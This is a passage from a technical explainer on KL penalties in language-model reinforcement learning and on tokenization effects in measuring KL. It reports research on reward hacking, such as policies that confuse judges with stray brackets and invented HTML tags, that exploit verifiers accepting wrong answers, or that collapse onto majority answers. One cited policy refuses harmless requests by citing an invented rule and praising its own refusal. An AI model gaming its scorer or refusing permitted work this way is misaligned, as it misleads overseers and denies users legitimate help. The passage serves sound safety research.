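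The limit falls slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. Rearranging the inequality, and using the fact that the entropy of a two-way choice is at most log 2, gives a rougher bound:

$$p\;\le\;\frac{K+\log 2}{\log(1/q)}.$$

Rarity enters only through a logarithm. At 5 nats, even a behaviour that the reference shows once in a billion responses could reach 27%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a better-known bound, Pinsker's inequality, under which *p* and *q* differ by at most √(*K*/2). This bound is much weaker for rare behaviours. At 0.01 nats it allows a rise of 7.1 percentage points. At 5 nats it allows a rise of 158 points, which is no limit because a probability cannot rise by more than 100.

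### Why several nats can look like very little

Sampling 400 responses from the reference and keeping the one with the highest score gives a KL of log 400 − 399/400, or about 5 nats, if there are no ties. This is a lot of selection, but over a 4,000-token response the KL averages only about 0.00125 nats per token.

The per-token average is the same whether the divergence is spread evenly or comes from one choice. Suppose the first token determines whether the policy cheats, and the policy cheats 61.5% of the time where the reference would cheat once in 10,000. After that token, it writes exactly as the reference would. The first token then accounts for all 5 nats and the other 3,999 for none. A slight preference for shorter sentences throughout the response could produce the same average. To guarantee that the policy cheats less than 0.38% of the time, a trainer would have to keep the average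 under 0.0000025 nats per token.

A trainer usually sets β instead of the KL. Moya and colleagues show how the two are related when the reward is 0 or 1. The objective is the pass rate minus β times the KL. At the start the KL is zero, so the objective equals the reference's pass rate, *a*. If training only ever improves the objective, it can't fall below *a* later, and since the pass rate is at most 1,

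$$K\;\le\;\frac{1-a}{\beta}.$$

The derivation assumes an idealized form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, but the bound holds for any policy that does at least as well on the objective as the reference. If the reference passes 40% of the time, a β of 0.1 limits the KL to 6 nats and a β of 0.001 limits it to 600. Guaranteeing 0.01 nats this way would take a β of 60, which would leave almost nothing for the policy to learn. A policy may stay far below these limits.

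### Does a penalty stop reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it using a "gold-standard" scorer in place of human judgement, to measure what the training reward missed. As training went on, the policy's reward kept rising while its gold-standard score began to fall. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold-standard score.

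Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, gave a theoretical reason why a penalty might fail, which applies when a reward has heavy-tailed errors. Very large errors are then uncommon, but not uncommon enough. Suppose the chance that a reference response gets a mistaken bonus above *t* points is 1/*t*². A bonus above a million points then has a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup>. If the policy produces such responses one time in a thousand, its average reward rises by at least 1,000 points, and the KL is only

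$$0.001\times\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}-0.001\approx 0.02\text{ nats}.$$

The other 99.9% of responses are no better than before. If the chance of a bonus above *t* were *e*<sup>−*t*</sup> instead, the same gain would require a KL of about 1,000 nats, and a penalty would prevent it. The argument assumes that the reward has no upper limit, so it doesn't apply when a program gives a reward of 0 or 1.

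Hacking also occurs with bounded rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to predict the 0 to 9 scores that a larger model gave to responses. They then trained policies against these judges and had the larger model evaluate the results. Every policy trained against a judge that scored without reasoning first ended up hacking severely, and most of these policies received the highest possible score from their own judge.

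To see whether a penalty would help, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against the largest of these judges, with the penalty weight β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The hacking was similar at every value. They do not report the KL that the policies reached, and it could have been large. Even at a β of 0.1, a gain of nine points would offset the penalty on up to 90 nats of KL, though this is only a rough guide because the training method rescales rewards. The experiment shows that ordinary penalty weights can fail to prevent hacking, but it does not show that hacking occurs at a small KL.

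A penalty did help in experiments by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), reported in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K maths problems. The scorer was either a program or a language model that saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

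| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the policies learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger one became far worse than before training. The penalty prevented most of that damage. When a program did the scoring, the policies had much less to exploit, and the penalty only hindered training. Liu and colleagues used a different judge, task and policy, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a penalty's usefulness against hacking has to be tested for each scorer.

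Gradient regularization, the method that did best in all four columns, penalizes how sharply the expected reward changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked rewards tend to be sharp peaks, because a small change in formatting can make a wrong answer score well. They estimate the penalty by comparing the gradient at the current parameters with the gradient after a small step along it. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete, and they warn that the method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong.

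Reference resets periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. On a summarization task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against human-written summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched this. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't benefit (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them). The Pythia result suggests that a policy's distance from the reference can matter less than where it ends up.

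### A limit on distance, not direction

A KL penalty depends only on the policy and the reference, so it contains no information about which high-scoring answers are right. Moya and colleagues make this precise for a program that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. If the labels on the accepted answers were swapped, so that the wrong ones became correct and the correct ones wrong, the rewards, the penalty and every update would stay the same, and training would produce the same policy. If that policy has fewer wrong accepted answers under the original labels, it has fewer correct ones under the swapped labels. So no rule based only on the program's verdicts, with or without a KL penalty, can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

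An experiment by Moya and colleagues shows that a large change in a language model's behaviour may require little KL. The task is to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. A program checks only the last two digits of the answer, and each prompt includes a hint whose last two digits are right and whose other digits are wrong. They first fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. If the fine-tuned model copied the hint as often as its examples did, raising the share of wrong answers that the program accepted from 30% to 97.2% required a KL of only about 1.05 nats. When Moya and colleagues revealed the true labels of a quarter of the accepted answers during training,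 95.2% of test answers were correct.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the best policy under a KL penalty. Answers that earn the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model, as do different tokenizations of one string. If the base model gives a correct answer 30% of the time and an accepted wrong one 10%, a quarter of its accepted answers are wrong. The best policy has the same proportion at every β. When β is small enough that nearly all answers are accepted, accepted wrong answers make up about 25% of the total, up from 10%.

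To see how real training departs from this ideal, Li and colleagues trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, a setup small enough that every probability could be computed exactly. The scorer accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. In the base model, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced this share to 2.5%. The problems share parameters, so training on the 63 problems where a given wrong answer was rejected also lowered its probability on the one where it was accepted. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16%, with wide variation between runs, and it rose to over 70% at a higher learning rate.

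A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the base model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers. With a different wrong answer for each problem, a β of 0.3 returned the mix to where it started and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, so the penalty prevented an improvement. It would help only if the base model's mix were better than the one training would otherwise reach.

### A few tokens can carry the change

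One would also expect a low average KL per token if training changed only a few important choices. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions of it trained by RLVR. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL from each of two distributions to their midpoint and can't exceed log 2. On the trained models' own responses to competition maths problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the one trained with SimpleRL, which constrains training more tightly. The average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end.

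The team then tested whether the remaining positions account for the gain in accuracy. They let the base model write, but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold. With SimpleRL on the AIME 2024 problems, changing 38 tokens per response, or 3.9%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Putting 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's responses brought accuracy back to 8%. With DAPO, raising accuracy from 8% to over 44% required changing about 280 tokens, or 7.8%.

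Most of the changed choices were already plausible under the base model. At positions with high divergence, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. But the total KL isn't necessarily small when few tokens change. If the base model gave each of those 38 tokens a probability of one half and the trained model always chose them, they would contribute 26 nats, or about 0.026 per token in a response of 1,000 tokens. A trainer can see such changes by logging the largest per-token divergences alongside the average.

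The penalty also tends to discourage a change more when the change involves more tokens. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, studied training without known answers, in which a model samples several responses to a question and earns a reward for each one that agrees with the majority. Accuracy rose and then collapsed, until the model gave the same final answer to entire batches of different questions. They argue that the penalty makes the collapse more likely to affect the answer than the reasoning. Each token that departs from the reference adds to the penalty, so the model can earn the whole reward with a much smaller penalty by changing a short answer than by changing all its reasoning.

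Suppose the reference would write "1" as its answer once in 10,000 responses, whatever the reasoning before it. Always writing "1" then adds 9.2 nats to the KL, however long the reasoning is. With the β of 0.005 that Ye and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.046 points, compared with a reward of one point for agreeing with the majority.

They compare changing only the answer with changing all the reasoning, but favouring reasoning that already leads to the answer sometimes gives a smaller KL. Suppose half of the reference's lines of reasoning lead to a certain answer 90% of the time, and the other half lead to it once in 10,000. Forcing the answer after every line of reasoning gives a KL of 4.7 nats, but also favouring the reasoning that already leads there lowers it to 0.8. When a collapsed answer has nothing to do with the question, though, hardly any reasoning leads to it, and changing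 the answer alone gives close to the smallest possible KL. Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by leaving the answer tokens out of the update. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best checkpoint from majority voting and 43.9% for training with the true answers.

### When the bound has force

The case for a KL penalty is stronger than these failures suggest, because making a common behaviour universal takes far less KL than making a rare one common. If the reference solves a problem 40% of the time, a policy can solve it every time with a KL of log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. The same KL could raise the frequency of a hack that the reference uses once in 10,000 responses to at most 14% of responses.

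The result from Li and colleagues strengthens the case. If the hack and the correct answer earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the reference's ratio of 1 hack to 4,000 correct answers, so hacks stay at about 0.025% even when the policy passes every time. A penalty therefore protects against the hack on problems that the reference often solves honestly, but it may give no protection on harder ones. If the reference finds the correct answer once in 100,000 attempts and the hack once in 10,000, about 91% of the best policy's accepted answers are hacks.

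Some hacks would exceed any modest limit on the KL. Liu and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty against a judge that reasons before scoring. In all of the roughly 100 responses they inspected, the policy refused a harmless request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and then praised its own refusal. If the original model would have done this one time in a million, doing it every time requires a KL of at least 13.8 nats, and a policy held to 5 nats could do it at most 41% of the time. A 5-nat limit would therefore have reduced the hacking but not made it rare.

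Trainers have mostly reported total KLs that are too large for strong guarantees. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in their early experiment, which is enough for a behaviour with a 1-in-10,000 chance under the original model to reach 90%.

### How does this compare with the tokenization gap?

At the KL values training usually reaches, how much behaviour can change within the limit matters much more than tokenization error. Tokenization is a risk only when a trainer scores tokens other than those the policy sampled. In the earlier rough estimate, based on the highest rate in Dong and Qin's audit, re-encoding made the score 0.1 nats too low. Adding 0.1 to a KL of 5 nats raises the highest possible rate of a 1-in-10,000 behaviour from 61.5% to 62.5%.

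The same error matters more when the measured KL is very small. If a trainer reports 0.01 nats and the true value is 0.11, the limit is 2.4% instead of 0.38%. So a developer who relies on the bound to keep a behaviour rare needs both a very small total KL and a score computed on the sampled tokens. The error could be much larger if a policy drifted far into non-canonical tokenizations, as in the earlier invented examples.

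## Can the penalty be put on strings instead, and what does it cost?

A trainer can compare two models on strings instead of tokens, but no exact method is practical for ordinary language models. Adding up the probabilities of many tokenizations can take about a thousand times as much computation as the usual penalty, and the result can still be too high or too low. Forbidding non-canonical tokenizations takes much less computation and makes the token and string divergences equal, but it also changes what the models write. Most trainers can keep the penalty on the sampled tokens and check how much of it comes from tokenization.

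### What would a string penalty change?

When the reward depends only on the text, the best policy is the same under a token penalty as under a string penalty. The best policy under a token penalty already splits each string into tokens as the reference does, so its tokenization term is zero. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) extends this argument to agents by grouping responses that decode to the same action. For example, a tool call may be the same action with or without spaces after its commas. If all the responses in a group have the same reward and consequences, penalizing token sequences leads to the same choice of actions as penalizing actions.

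The two penalties differ for policies that have not reached the optimum. In the earlier example of the word "the", a token penalty counts 1.61 nats of divergence that no reader could notice, while a string penalty counts none. All the divergence allowed under a string penalty would therefore be available for changes in the text. But a string penalty would also no longer pull the policy towards the reference's tokenizations, so the policy could drift into unusual splits without being penalized.

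### Adding up the tokenizations

The most direct approach is to compute each string's probability by summing over its tokenizations. Geh and colleagues show why a fast exact method that works for every model is unlikely to exist. They first prove that finding a string's most probable tokenization is NP-complete, by encoding a logical formula as a string. The string repeats "abc" once for each variable in the formula. The vocabulary allows each "abc" to be split as "a" + "bc", which stands for true, or "ab" + "c", which stands for false, so every tokenization sets all the variables. The string ends with one "d" for each clause of the formula, and the model gives that "d" a high probability only if the earlier splits satisfy the clause. A tokenization with a high overall probability therefore exists only if the formula has a solution.

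The proof that the sum is #P-hard uses the same idea, except that the total probability gives the number of solutions. Both proofs use specially constructed models, so the sum could be easier to compute for trained ones. In practice, though, researchers estimate it from samples.

Importance sampling, the usual way to estimate a string's probability, generates each tokenization token by token, which takes one run of the network per token. Pohl and colleagues instead list every tokenization that splits one canonical token in two, then randomly draw others below a length limit, without repeats. The network can score each finished tokenization in a single run. With 1,000 tokenizations per string, their method was 1.4 to 36.5 times faster than importance sampling. Because no tokenization appears twice, the sum of their probabilities can never exceed the string's true probability. Importance sampling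 gave a lower figure than this sum in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and the task, so in those cases its estimate was certainly too low.

Used as a penalty, even the faster method takes 2,000 scorings per response (1,000 tokenizations under each of two models), while the ordinary penalty takes two. The method also captures less of the probability as responses get longer. Suppose a response has 20 words that the model splits unusually 5% of the time, independently of each other. The canonical tokenization then has 36% of the string's probability, and tokenizations with one unusual split have another 38%. The remaining 26% is spread over the far more numerous tokenizations with two or more unusual splits.

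### Why two lower bounds don't bound the ratio

A KL penalty needs the ratio of two string probabilities, and a lower bound on each doesn't limit their ratio in either direction. Let *L*<sub>π</sub> and *L*<sub>ref</sub> be the partial sums for the two models, and let *c*<sub>π</sub> and *c*<sub>ref</sub> be the shares of the string's probability that these sums capture. Then

$$\log\frac{\bar\pi(s)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}=\log\frac{L_\pi}{L_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\log\frac{c_{\mathrm{ref}}}{c_\pi}.$$

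The last term is unknown and can be positive or negative. If the sum contains only the canonical tokenization, the shares are the canonical shares κ from earlier, and using the partial sums gives the re-encoded KL score. In the example with strings A and B, the canonical tokenization of the unacceptable answer B has a probability of 0.009 under both models, so the estimated log-ratio for B is 0, although the true value is log 50, or about 3.9.

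The error can also go the other way. Vieira and colleagues found that for the opening of a Wikipedia article about the actor Robert Boulter, GPT-2 gives the canonical tokenization only 2.7% of the text's total probability and gives three other tokenizations more. If training raised this share to 50% without changing how often the model writes the text, counting only the canonical tokenization would give a log-ratio of 2.9 instead of the true value of 0.

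A trainer can reduce these errors by always including the tokenization the policy sampled. For B, the sum then covers both forms and the log-ratio is exact. For longer strings, the reference model may still put much of its probability on tokenizations outside the sum, which would make the ratio too high.

Importance sampling also underestimates log probabilities on average, even though its estimates of the probabilities themselves are correct on average. For example, if an estimate is equally likely to be half the true probability or one and a half times it, the logarithm of the estimate averages 0.14 below the correct value. These errors cancel in the log ratio only if they are equally large for both models.

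### Allowing only canonical output

If neither model can produce a non-canonical token sequence, each string has only one possible tokenization, so computing its probability requires no sum over tokenizations. The token-sequence KL then equals the string KL.

Chatzi and colleagues enforce this during sampling, in what they call canonical generation. At each step they set to zero the probability of every token that would make the response non-canonical, and scale up the others to compensate:

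$$\tilde\pi(t\mid y_{<t})=\frac{\pi(t\mid y_{<t})}{z_\pi(y_{<t})}\quad\text{for allowed tokens } t,$$

where *z*<sub>π</sub> is the total probability of the allowed tokens. With a BPE tokenizer, the sampler doesn't need to re-encode the whole response to decide whether a token is allowed. It can decode just the last token and the candidate, encode the result, and check whether the same two tokens come back.

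Testing every token in the vocabulary at each step would still be slow, so the sampler uses the Gumbel-Max trick. It adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and ranks the tokens by the result. Choosing the top token is equivalent to sampling from the model. To sample from the restricted model instead, the sampler tests tokens in rank order and chooses the first one that passes. If allowed tokens have 99% of the probability, this takes fewer than 1.02 tests per generated token on average.

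Chatzi and colleagues, who found almost no difference between ordinary and canonical sampling on German maths problems, also compared the two on three other tasks in German. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Task and measure | Llama, ordinary | Llama, canonical | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, quality score | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spell checking, similarity to the original | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
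| Rephrasing, similarity in meaning | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Canonical sampling never scored higher than ordinary sampling, but the differences were small and applied only to the 5% to 19% of responses that ordinary sampling would have made non-canonical. Canonical sampling increased the time per token by at most 15%.

Using this for a KL penalty takes more work than sampling does. The trainer has to restrict both models when it computes log-probabilities, so that each token's log-ratio becomes

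$$\log\frac{\pi(t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t\mid y_{<t})}-\log\frac{z_\pi(y_{<t})}{z_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{<t})}.$$

If the trainer leaves out the second term, it scores samples from one distribution with probabilities from another, as with top-*k* sampling. At a position where the policy gives 10% of its probability to forbidden tokens and the reference gives 1%, the log-ratio is then about 0.1 nats too low. Computing *z* requires knowing which tokens are allowed, and the Gumbel-Max trick doesn't provide that. A trainer could build a table in advance of which pairs of tokens are allowed. At one bit per pair, the table would take about 2 gigabytes for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

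The test on the last two tokens can also fail when a tokenizer splits the text at spaces and punctuation before merging. GPT-2's encoder keeps two line breaks as separate tokens only when a letter follows. The test would reject both the separate line breaks and the merged token followed by a letter, so the model could not start a new paragraph after a blank line. Vieira and colleagues' corrections for such cases sometimes accept a non-canonical pair.

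### How the restriction changes the text

Restricting a model to canonical tokens changes how often it writes each string, and the change depends on the method. Vieira and colleagues compare masking forbidden tokens at each step (local) with discarding every non-canonical response and sampling again (global). Suppose half of a model's responses begin with X and half with Y. After X, the model gives 90% of its probability to unusual splits of the text that follows, and after Y it gives them none. Masking still leaves half the responses beginning with X, but resampling discards most of the responses that begin with X, so they make up only 9% of the ones it keeps.

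In this example masking preserves the text better, but it can force a model into an improbable continuation that resampling would have discarded. Resampling keeps the relative probabilities of all canonical sequences. To get the same result from masked samples, a trainer can weight each one by the product of its *z* values.

In tests on real text, neither method was always better. For Llama 3.1 8B on WikiText, the log-loss fell from 248.2 bits per string to 245.8 with masking and 246.8 with resampling. On the Penn Treebank, masking made no visible difference, while resampling gave the 1.4-bit gain shown in the earlier table. Resampling also takes more compute, because at this model's unprompted canonicality rate of 0.38, it needs an average of 2.6 attempts per response.

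These improvements are in the probability of token sequences. As Chatzi and colleagues warn, they need not carry over to strings, and in the earlier example with resampling the string KL rose. The reason is that some of the original model's divergence over tokens comes from non-canonical tokenizations of text it already writes at the right rate. Forbidding those tokenizations removes this part of the divergence without improving the text. For resampling, the reduction in the string KL from the data to the model is

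$$\log\frac1Z-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data}}\left[\log\frac{1}{\kappa(s)}\right],$$

which is negative if the model writes the data's strings less canonically than its own responses. In the earlier example, it is 0.288 − 0.347 = −0.059.

For real models it may often be positive. The first term is 1.9 bits for the smallest GPT-2. The second would be about 0.6 bits on the Penn Treebank if the 0.30% gap that Chirkova and colleagues found on other news text applies there too. The model would then be about 1.3 bits per string closer to the data.

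In a third approach, Vieira and colleagues build the mask into the model and continue training it, so that the network no longer has to learn which splits are canonical. Their objective combines the log-loss on new text with a KL penalty towards the original model:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{log-loss}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{masked model}\,\|\,\text{original model}).$$

They trained two GPT-2 models this way, with λ between 0.001 and 0.2. Fine-tuning itself lowered the small model's log-loss on the Penn Treebank from about 201 bits to 144. Compared with fine-tuning the same model without a mask, adding the mask lowered the log-loss by at most 0.3 bits and in one case raised it by 0.1.

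The penalty in this objective can't reach zero, because only one of the two models is masked. A canonical model's KL from the original is at least log(1/*Z*), which is 1.9 bits (1.3 nats) for the smallest GPT-2. A trainer who wants the measured KL to equal the string KL should therefore mask the reference too.

The mask also has to stay on after release, because training with it never directly adjusts the probabilities of the tokens it forbids. If a developer removes the mask, the policy may write text that the penalty didn't cover.

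### Comparing models byte by byte

A text is the same sequence of bytes however a tokenizer splits it, so models with different tokenizers can be compared on bytes. Most work on this comes from distillation, where developers train a student model to imitate a teacher's next-token probabilities. If the student and teacher have different tokenizers, those probabilities refer to different vocabularies.

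Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, convert a model with one BPE vocabulary into an equivalent model with another. Converting to bytes, or to a vocabulary that contains only the original's earlier merges, is exact and takes a constant number of network runs per token. Converting between two arbitrary vocabularies can take exponentially many runs. Their approximation takes about half a second to compute one token's probability, or more than half an hour for a 4,000-token response.

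Their conversion assumes that the original model writes only canonical sequences, so it is unsuitable for detecting a shift in tokenization. The product of all the next-byte probabilities in a response, including its end, is the probability of the canonical tokenization alone. A penalty that sums the log-ratios of these next-byte probabilities would give the re-encoded KL score again, which is −0.35 in the example with A and B. If both models do write only canonical sequences, the ordinary penalty on tokens already equals the string KL. The conversion therefore adds nothing when the policy and reference share a tokenizer, but it would be useful if a trainer wanted a reference from another model family.

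Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, start from a sum that includes non-canonical tokenizations, which they approximate because the exact sum takes a lot of computation. They also add a second output layer to the student, which predicts up to ten bytes for each token, and compute the KL between these predictions and the teacher's byte probabilities. They remove this layer after training. Used as a penalty, this method would have a serious weakness, because the student writes with its original output layer, and the byte-level KL affects that layer only through the parts of the network that both layers share.

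Another method needs less computation because it works on one token at a time. In *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) assign each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that is a prefix of it. If the teacher gives 17% to one token and 9% to another, and "bell" is the longest match for both, the student's target for "bell" is 26%. They report that this is exact at more than 99% of training positions. In most of the remaining positions, a student token covers several teacher tokens, and they use a lower bound.

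The method is exact only if the student's tokenizer always takes the longest match. BPE doesn't always do so. For example, GPT-2 splits "Thing" into "T" + "hing". The method can also transfer tokenization patterns along with the text. In code, where tokenizers group spaces differently, training on positions that contained only spaces or tabs reduced one student's pass rate from 49% to 9%. Wang and colleagues now leave those positions out.

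Models that read and write bytes avoid the conversion. Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, argues that these models should become the standard because any two of them choose among the same 256 values at each step. For a model that outputs only bytes, such as ByT5, each text has a single byte sequence, so the ordinary KL is the string KL.

Other byte-level models group bytes into patches to save computation, which can again allow the same text to be encoded in many ways. In Bolmo, for example, each output is a byte with a marker for whether a patch ends there, so the same text can have many sequences of markers. By the same argument as for tokens, a KL over bytes and markers is at least as large as the string KL. Haltiuk proposes adding the probabilities of the two marker options at each step and comparing only the next bytes. That suits distillation, but a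 penalty computed this way would ignore differences in where the models end their patches, which can affect the bytes they write later.

According to Haltiuk, converting an existing model to Bolmo's design takes less than 1% of its pretraining budget. Using bytes also disadvantages some languages, because the standard encoding uses more bytes per character for most non-Latin scripts.

### Training on varied tokenizations

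Developers can also train a model on several tokenizations of each text, which makes it less sensitive to how a prompt is split. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) traces this technique to work on machine translation in 2018 and 2020. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, varying the splits during pretraining made a small model only mildly more robust. Varying them during fine-tuning helped much more and didn't lower accuracy on canonically tokenized text.

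Splitting only the examples in the prompt helped less. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved word puzzles given ten worked examples. Splitting the question lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 72.3% when the examples were tokenized canonically, and from 86.4% to 80.7% when they were split randomly.

Robustness to prompts is useful, since the penalty doesn't cover unusually split ones. But if the model also learns to write varied tokenizations, the token-sequence KL becomes a worse measure of its text. Geh and colleagues expect models trained this way to give more probability to non-canonical tokenizations, though they don't measure it. This would raise the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its output is, which splits in the same way as the KL:

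$$H(\text{tokens})=H(\text{strings})+\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[H(\text{tokenization}\mid s)\big].$$

Suppose a response contains 100 words and the model splits each word into tokens in one of two equally likely ways. The last term is then 100 × log 2, or 69 nats, even if the text is completely predictable. If reinforcement learning trains the policy to use the canonical split every time, its KL from the reference rises by 69 nats with no change in the text. A developer who wants only the robustness could vary the splits in prompts and keep the responses canonical.

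### A cheap check

A trainer can log the share of non-canonical rollouts beside the KL, whichever tokens it scores. This requires the sampled token IDs but no extra runs of the network. Vieira and colleagues advise decoding and re-encoding the rollouts as bytes. Common software silently drops or replaces bytes that don't form a complete character, so a response cut off mid-character can otherwise look non-canonical when it isn't.

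In the example with A and B, the share of non-canonical rollouts rises from 1.1% under the reference to 50.1% under the policy, which would be easy to detect even if the re-encoded KL score were low. Detecting a small share takes many rollouts. If none of 2,000 rollouts is non-canonical, the true share could still be about 0.15%. Top-*p* sampling hides some of the non-canonical probability, so the trainer should draw rollouts for this check from the full distribution.

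A rising share doesn't prove that the policy tokenizes the same text differently. It may have started to write more Turkish or more misspelled words, which the reference would also split unusually. To tell these cases apart, the trainer can estimate the tokenization term on a small sample of rollouts. For each rollout *y*, let *S* be a set of tokenizations of the same text that includes *y*, the canonical one and others close to it. The estimate is the average of

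$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\sum_{y'\in S}\pi(y')}{\sum_{y'\in S}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

For "the", *S* contains both tokenizations, so the second term is zero and the estimate averages to the correct 1.61 nats.

With 50 rollouts and 200 tokenizations of each, the estimate takes 20,000 scorings, as many as the ordinary penalty uses for 10,000 rollouts. A trainer could run it at occasional checkpoints. The sample should include canonical rollouts, because the tokenization term is also positive when a policy has become more canonical than its reference. In long responses, it is best to concentrate the scorings on rare words, where Chirkova and colleagues found most of the uncertainty about tokenization.

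The estimate uses partial sums, so it can be too high or too low. If it changes noticeably when the trainer doubles the number of tokenizations, *S* was too small. If it is stable and close to zero while the non-canonical share rises, a change in the text probably caused the rise.
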